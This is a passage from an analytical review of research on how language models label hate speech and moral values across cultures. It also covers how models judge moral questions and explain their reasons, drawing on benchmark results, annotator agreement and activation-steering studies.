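On average, the majority labels from any two countries agreed on 74% of the memes. Agreement was 78% between the United States and Germany and 67% between the United States and India. On memes about transgender people, American and Chinese annotators agreed only 42% of the time. The team asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India why annotators from those countries disagreed. About 85% of the reasons they gave were cultural, such as social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries.

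But annotators also often disagreed for other reasons. When Bui and colleagues formed groups at random from all five countries, the groups' labels agreed on 79% of the memes. Drawing each group from a single country raised disagreement only from 21% to about 26%.

National differences remain even when annotators share a language. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) collected labels for 1,580 English posts from annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States, and found that nationality significantly affected their labels.

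Culture also seems to matter when researchers train a classifier. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2025), in *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian*, used training data from other languages to improve the detection of toxic Persian text. Data from a culturally similar country helped more than data from a culturally distant one, though shared vocabulary or script could explain part of the benefit.

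These findings complicate the cultural explanation of the gap. If hate speech labels also depend on culture, culture can explain the gap only if it affects moral labels more, and none of these studies measured both. Results on the Brazilian comments suggest the opposite, since machine translation lowered the hate speech scores and barely changed the moral ones.

### What the models know about other cultures

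Bui and colleagues also tested five large models that can read images. GPT-4o's accuracy on the English memes was 76% against the American labels and 63% against the Indian ones. The American labels were the best match in 42 of 50 combinations of model, meme language and input. Writing the prompt in the local language made no reliable difference, and naming the country usually lowered accuracy slightly. The models' American slant therefore affected a plain yes-or-no question about hate speech, and a simple instruction didn't correct it.

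Those models date from 2024, and newer results are mixed. *Macaron* tested 21 models on 11,862 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, written by native annotators and covering 20 countries. Models in reasoning mode answered 80.8% correctly and did nearly as well in local languages as in English. This is evidence against the idea that models generally lack cultural knowledge. However, some correct answers must be guesses, and recognising the right answer is easier than applying the knowledge to an ambiguous post.

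*CURE* (2025) tested language models on scenarios covering 145 countries. The models judged 75 to 82% of the scenarios correctly, but when asked to justify their judgements, they often gave fluent explanations that were inappropriate for the culture in question.

Hossain and Afli (2026) also scored both answers and explanations in *CRaFT*. They translated 50 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, into Arabic, Bengali and Spanish, and put them to GPT-4o, DeepSeek and FANAR. The scores measured how well an explanation fitted the culture, how far it deviated, how consistent it was and how it adapted to the language. Cultural fluency fell in Arabic, rose in Bengali and hardly changed in Spanish. GPT-4o adapted best to each language but was less consistent than FANAR, which was more rigid. As with the moral scores, how well a language is represented doesn't explain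 the pattern, since it would predict worse results in Bengali than in Spanish.

The Persian benchmark points to a narrower gap in knowledge. Five of the eight models found more than 80% of the attacks on migrants and on ethnic or religious minorities, which are common targets in many countries. None found more than 61% of the attacks on human rights activists, journalists and academics. Recognising those attacks may require knowing people's roles in Iranian politics. The low scores could also come from overlapping categories, since an activist can easily count as a "domestic political opponent", which is a separate option.

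### One annotator for a whole culture

Trager and colleagues had one annotator per language for English, Italian and Persian. When a model's labels differ from that annotator's, the difference may reflect something the model misses about the culture, or only the annotator's own judgment.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, measured how much each of these matters. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from not offensive to extremely offensive, and to complete a questionnaire on moral values. Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of world regions, and were highest in the Arab countries and Latin America. Giving people a definition of offensive language reduced the regional differences but didn't remove them.

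Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, while country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Two raters from the same country could therefore easily disagree about as much as two raters from different countries. All the participants were fluent in English, which may have made the countries look more alike than they are.

Moral values explained a small part of the disagreement. People who scored one point higher on care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for purity was 0.05. A country's average care and purity scores had no significant effect. Concern for care and purity also helped explain the differences between regions, but these effects were small too. Judging offence is therefore partly a moral judgement, which makes it harder to treat one task in the 2025 study as superficial and the other as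 moral.

Annotators from the same country also agree only moderately. *Multi3Hate* reports a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.39 and 0.47 for its five countries. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) had three annotators from the same country label tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the average kappa across its English-speaking countries was 0.57. These figures are for hate speech, where annotators choose from fewer labels than the ten moral ones.

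The choice of tweets creates a similar problem. The tweets in the Portuguese part of MFTCXplain all date from the day a well-known minister broke with the president. Those labelled loyalty or betrayal contain 30% of the words, compared with 11% in English, which may reflect that event rather than a Brazilian concern with loyalty. Many of the Persian tweets are about strikes and protests, so they also reflect particular events.

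Researchers could separate culture from these other influences by adapting the design of *Multi3Hate*. Several annotators in each country would label the same translated tweets for both hate speech and moral values. If a model matched one country's annotators much better than another's, and the difference was larger for the moral labels, culture would explain part of the gap between the two tasks.

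## Tests that ask for a moral judgement and its reasons

Trager and colleagues asked models which moral value a tweet expressed, and took wrong answers as a sign of weak moral reasoning. But the models never had to judge whether anything was right or wrong, or defend a moral view. In several studies from 2026, researchers did ask models for moral judgements, and in some they also asked for the reasons. These studies give a better idea of what the label scores don't measure.

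### Naming a value, judging an act and giving reasons

Suppose someone tweets, "The way they danced in that church was filthy." A reader who sees nothing wrong with dancing in church can still tell that the writer is appealing to purity, and would label the tweet "degradation" without judging the dancing. Judging it would mean deciding whether the dancers did anything wrong. Reasoning about it would mean supporting that decision, for instance by weighing the dancers' freedom against the offence to other worshippers.

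Someone can also judge and reason well without being able to name the value involved. A person may explain clearly why an official shouldn't take bribes but not know whether a given team of annotators would label the bribery cheating or subversion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes reasoning as explicit thinking in which a person tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question, responsibly guided by their view of the reasons. In moral reasoning, the question is usually what one ought to do. One of its examples is a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or join the Free French forces in England. An annotator could label the two claims care and loyalty in a few seconds, but the labels would not help the student decide between them.

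By this definition, neither task in MFTCXplain tests moral reasoning as a whole. But the encyclopedia also treats recognising moral issues as an integral part of reasoning about them. A model that can't recognise that loyalty is at stake is unlikely to weigh it properly against anything else. Moral labelling therefore tests an early part of moral reasoning but not the weighing.

### Which label takes more moral judgement

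Labelling hate speech arguably takes more moral judgement than labelling moral violations. An annotator can label a tweet "harm" without agreeing that anyone did harm. To label a tweet hate speech, the annotator may have to judge the writer's conduct by deciding whether harsh criticism has become abuse.

*Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* gives a borderline case, asking whether calling someone a "male chauvinist pig" is hate speech if the speaker is righteous in doing so. Anyone who thinks the answer depends on righteousness has to judge whether the speaker was justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* lists other open questions, including what the "hate" refers to and what harm hate speech does. A detailed definition can settle some of these questions in advance, but applying words such as "abuse" and "insult" still requires some evaluation.

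The reply is that recognising a value also takes moral understanding. Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "generous" and "lewd" thick terms, because they describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out an argument by John McDowell about such words:

1. If a thick term were just a neutral description with an attitude added, an outsider could learn which things it applies to without understanding the attitude.
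2. No outsider could do this, because applying the term correctly to new cases requires a grasp of its evaluative point.
3. So nobody can split the term into a neutral description and an attitude.

If McDowell is right, a model that labelled new tweets correctly would have to understand why people care about purity or loyalty, though it wouldn't have to share those values. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "lewd" can still predict what others will call lewd, as long as they can imagine sharing that outlook.

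The second step is open to dispute. Neutral features may always accompany whatever people call lewd, even if they are not part of the word's meaning. An outsider, perhaps a trained classifier, could learn those features from experience. BERTimbau did well on the Brazilian moral labels, but its test comments came from the same source as its training comments, so the test contained few of the new cases that McDowell's argument concerns.

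So the two labels require different kinds of moral skill, though neither requires an argument. Applying the hate-speech label sometimes requires judging the writer, while applying the moral label always requires some understanding of what the writer values.

### Categories made for intuitions

The moral labels have a further problem as a test of reasoning because, according to the theory behind them, people seldom reach moral judgements by reasoning. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) defines moral judgements as evaluations of a person's actions or character against virtues that a culture treats as obligatory. It defines moral reasoning as consciously working through information about people, in steps, to reach such a judgement. In moral intuition, the judgement comes suddenly, without awareness of any steps.

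Haidt argued that people usually reach a moral judgement by intuition and then look for reasons, more like a lawyer building a case than a judge seeking the truth. Part of his evidence came from a study of how Americans and Brazilians judged offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt but usually still called the acts wrong. How much an act would bother them predicted their judgement better than their claims about harm did.

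Moral Foundations Theory grew out of this account. Graham and colleagues (2013) write in *Moral Foundations Theory* that moral intuitions fall into families, which the theory was meant to identify. A foundation label therefore names a kind of intuition. A model that confuses loyalty with authority has misidentified the writer's intuition, but it hasn't necessarily reasoned badly about what the writer should do.

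This objection has limits. Working out what a stranger feels from a twenty-word tweet may take reasoning, even if the stranger did none. Haidt also says he is describing how people judge, not how they should, so he gives no grounds for ignoring reasoning in a model that people might consult for advice. Other researchers interpret the evidence differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an explanation, based on social norms about moral reasoning, for why people fail to find reasons. It also mentions a more optimistic view, that checking one's judgements for consistency helps reconcile quick reactions with slower thought.

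If Haidt is right that people mostly make up their reasons after judging, though, tests that compare a model's reasons with people's are also harder to interpret. Two people with the same intuition may well justify it differently, and a model could give different reasons from both without having judged any worse.

### Do models distinguish the foundations internally?

A wrong label could mean that the model lacks the concept, or that it has the concept but doesn't know how the annotators use the word. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the concepts inside 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. The team gave the models about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and calculated a direction for it:

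direction for care = average activations on care scenarios − average activations on contrasting scenarios

The team then measured how far the activations for Reddit comments pointed in each direction. The models saw only the comments, and the team used the human labels just to group the results.

Seven of the 14 models were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, comments about the foundation scored higher in its direction than a comparison set did. The standardised distance between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, which is a modest separation. AUC was above 0.55 in every combination, compared with 0.50 for guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team reported each combination at the layer that best separated the two sets.

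The team also tested whether these directions affect what a model does. They added a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model answered a standard questionnaire on moral values:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The model endorsed that foundation more strongly with a positive α and less strongly with a negative α. The response was close to linear in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. So the directions influence the models' answers about values and aren't just an unused by-product of vocabulary.

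These results make it less likely that models score low on moral classification because they lack the concepts entirely. The 14 models included Llama 3.1 70B, which did badly on the moral labels of the Brazilian comments. But the study leaves two kinds of labelling error unexplained. It merged virtue with vice, so it can't explain why a model answers "care" where annotators chose "harm". The comparison set for the 35 results also appears to consist of breaches of social convention, so those results don't show whether a model can tell one moral wrong from another, such as cheating from betrayal.

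People can use the five foundations consistently when the text is clear. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues had three annotators assign one foundation to each of 229 one-sentence descriptions of what a person did. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.895, far above the low to moderate agreement among the annotators of the Twitter corpus. Many of the descriptions came from psychologists' collections of moral scenarios, and annotators didn't have to guess what a writer felt. Much of the disagreement over tweets therefore probably comes from the tweets, and from allowing several labels for each, rather than from the categories.

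### Moral questions with two possible answers

When a moral question has only two possible answers, models score about as well as they do on hate speech. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected new answers from people and models to 500 items from ETHICS, a public set of moral questions. The items cover five areas, such as whether an act is wrong, whether an excuse is reasonable and whether someone deserves what they expect. Three people from a pool of five answered each item.

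Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items. Four smaller open models matched it on 79% to 86%. Any two annotators agreed 88% of the time, although matching a majority is a little easier than matching one person.

The kappa figures for the models (up to 0.857) and the annotators (0.755) aren't comparable, because they imply different levels of chance agreement. The models' figure implies only 22%, even though every question had two answers. The annotators' figure implies about 51%, and at that level the best model's kappa would be about 0.77.

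Those models are newer than the ones Trager and colleagues used. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) provides a closer comparison because it includes Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models in MFTCXplain. Given short stories with one moral and one immoral action each, Llama picked the moral action 74.8% of the time. Its F1 for detecting hate speech in English tweets, with the zero-shot prompt, was 0.739. The texts and metrics differ, but there is no sign here that a yes-or-no moral question is much harder for Llama than a yes-or-no question about hate speech.

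The same study also suggests how much the number of options matters. GPT-5 chose the moral action in 98.8% of the stories, but when it rated everyday situations on a five-point scale from very bad to very good, it matched the reference answer at most 56.8% of the time. People disagree over whether something is "bad" or "very bad", as they do over whether a tweet expresses care or harm, and this is a more likely explanation for the lower score than worse moral judgement by the model.

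As with HateCheck, models may have seen ETHICS and the story collection in training. Machidon and colleagues collected new human answers, but that doesn't remove the problem, since most of them would presumably agree with the published ones.

### Judging a person with a mixed record

Zhang and colleagues studied how a model's judgements fit together, so they didn't need reference answers. They described one act by each of two people to ten current models and asked which person was morally better. From about 17,000 such choices, they calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Every act starts with 1,000 points, and the winner of each comparison gains points while the loser loses some.

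They then combined acts into 160 profiles, each describing a person by two acts from different foundations, and had the models make another 12,000 choices between these people. If a model judged a person by adding up its ratings of their two acts, that sum would predict its rating of the person.

The sum explained 73% of the variation in the profile ratings, so the models' judgements of people followed largely from their judgements of single acts. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. The benchmark grades acts from −2 to +2. Running into a burning building to save a stranger is +2, returning a lost wallet with the cash is +1, and punching a friend during an argument is −1. The team compared people who had one extreme virtue and one minor wrong with people who had two minor virtues. The summed ratings of the two groups were almost equal, at 2,119 and 2,120, but the models rated the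 first group 35 points higher on average. In the usual Elo formula, a 35-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons.

This preference for the extreme virtue was small, but all ten models had it. It remained when the team regrouped the profiles using human ratings of the acts, and when they compared only profiles with closely matched sums.

The team gave ten of the comparisons to 25 participants, who were less sure than the models. When one person's record was clearly better, participants agreed with the models in 91% of choices. When the choice was between an extreme virtue with a minor wrong and two minor virtues, they agreed in only 62%, and the margin of error included an even split. The models were thus more uniform than people on the cases that people find debatable. Machidon and colleagues found a milder uniformity, with their three leading models agreeing with one another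 on 91% of verdicts.

A label score couldn't reveal any of this, because it records which values a model names and not how much weight the model gives them. But because the ratings come only from the choices, they don't show whether a stable set of weights results from careful reasoning or from something closer to the quick intuitions Haidt describes. Each profile also has only two acts, so the study can't show whether the models add acts together or average them.

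### The grounds people and models give

Machidon and colleagues tested whether models reach their verdicts for the same reasons as people by asking both to select their reasons from a list. For everyday wrongs, models and people could pick any of ten principles, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. For excuses, they first classified the excuse as irrelevant, morally right, morally wrong or a sign that the duty was impossible to fulfil, then picked principles if the case was a moral one. For questions of justice, they chose a single reason, such as whether the person deserved the treatment.

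The table shows how much these grounds overlapped. The rows on principles use Jaccard similarity, and the other two rows give the share of matching choices.

| Grounds | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Type of excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Ground for a justice verdict | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

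Models' reasons overlapped less with people's than their verdicts did, and the paper concludes that agreeing with people doesn't make a model aligned with them. But people's reasons also differed from each other, and replacing one of the two people with a model lowered the overlap in reasons by only 0.03 to 0.10. The middle column also includes the four smaller models, so it may understate how close the leading models come to people.

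People agreed on 88% of verdicts, but the principles they chose for everyday wrongs overlapped by only 0.42. The Reddit annotators likewise disagreed more about which foundations a comment expressed than about whether it was moral.

Some differences between people and models were systematic, however. Annotators most often called a bad excuse irrelevant (38% of their answers), while the models most often called it morally wrong (56% to 57%). In one item, a driver who should pay cash at a toll booth gives having stolen the car as an excuse. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't cancel the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

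The models may have taken "morally wrong" to describe the theft, which would be another case of not knowing the annotators' convention. This explanation is less convincing for the item in which someone declines to walk the dog because they walked it yesterday. All three annotators called this excuse irrelevant, but several models again chose "morally wrong", which seems too strong for a missed walk.

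Models also mentioned promise-keeping much less than people did. For excuses, annotators chose it more than any other principle, at 27% of their choices, while models more often cited harm, respect and justice. A chatbot that treats a broken promise mainly as disrespect might recommend an apology where a person would expect the promise to be kept.

In all of these cases, the models selected grounds from a list and didn't have to build an argument, so this part of the test has some of the same weaknesses as labelling tweets. Machidon and colleagues collected free-text explanations for two of the five areas but haven't analysed them yet. All five annotators came from a broadly Central European background, so another group might have chosen different grounds.

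### Reasoning written out in steps

Huang and colleagues had models write out their reasoning, which the chain-of-thought prompt in MFTCXplain did not allow. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B worked through 1,200 scenarios in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at it from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, another model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism (based on an act's consequences), Kantian ethics (based on duties) and virtue ethics (based on what a person of good character would do).

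The leading theory changed from one step to the next in 55% to 58% of cases, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same one throughout. This is still steadier than picking one of five theories at random at each step, which would produce a change in 80% of cases and a constant theory in fewer than 1% of answers. The leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a slight shift of emphasis could count as a change.

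Human annotators considered 94% of the changes they checked logically justified, but the scoring model almost never rated changes that way. Llama's average score for justified changes was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average includes the 17.7% of answers with no change, which automatically scored 1, so the rest must have averaged about 0.02. Because people who read the same kind of steps disagreed so strongly with the scoring model, Llama's low overall score is weak evidence of disorganised reasoning.

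Sticking to one theory didn't help in any case. In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios under four conditions.

| Accuracy | Free choice of theory | One fixed theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Reasoning in steps raised accuracy by seven points, but only when the models could draw on several theories. The MFTCXplain prompts included neither reasoning steps nor several theories. The seven-point gain doesn't establish that written steps would have improved MFTCXplain's moral labels, because the scenarios that produced it required a judgement rather than a match with an annotator's category.

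The models were easier to persuade when their answers had switched theories. The team challenged 40 answers from Llama and Qwen with three kinds of argument each. The models gave way, at least partly, in 88% of the challenges to answers that had switched theories, compared with 68% for answers that had kept to one. Most of the difference came from arguments about consequences. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 20 answers. A test of labels couldn't have detected the effect, because the model never has to defend its answer.

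Written steps are imperfect evidence of how a model reaches its judgement. Earlier research found that models often write a justification for an answer they have already reached, much as Haidt says people do. Huang and colleagues could partly predict the mix of theories in each step from the activations of Llama and Qwen, but they took those activations after the model had written the step. Human readers rated the answers' coherence at about 81 out of 100 on average, however often the leading theory had changed.
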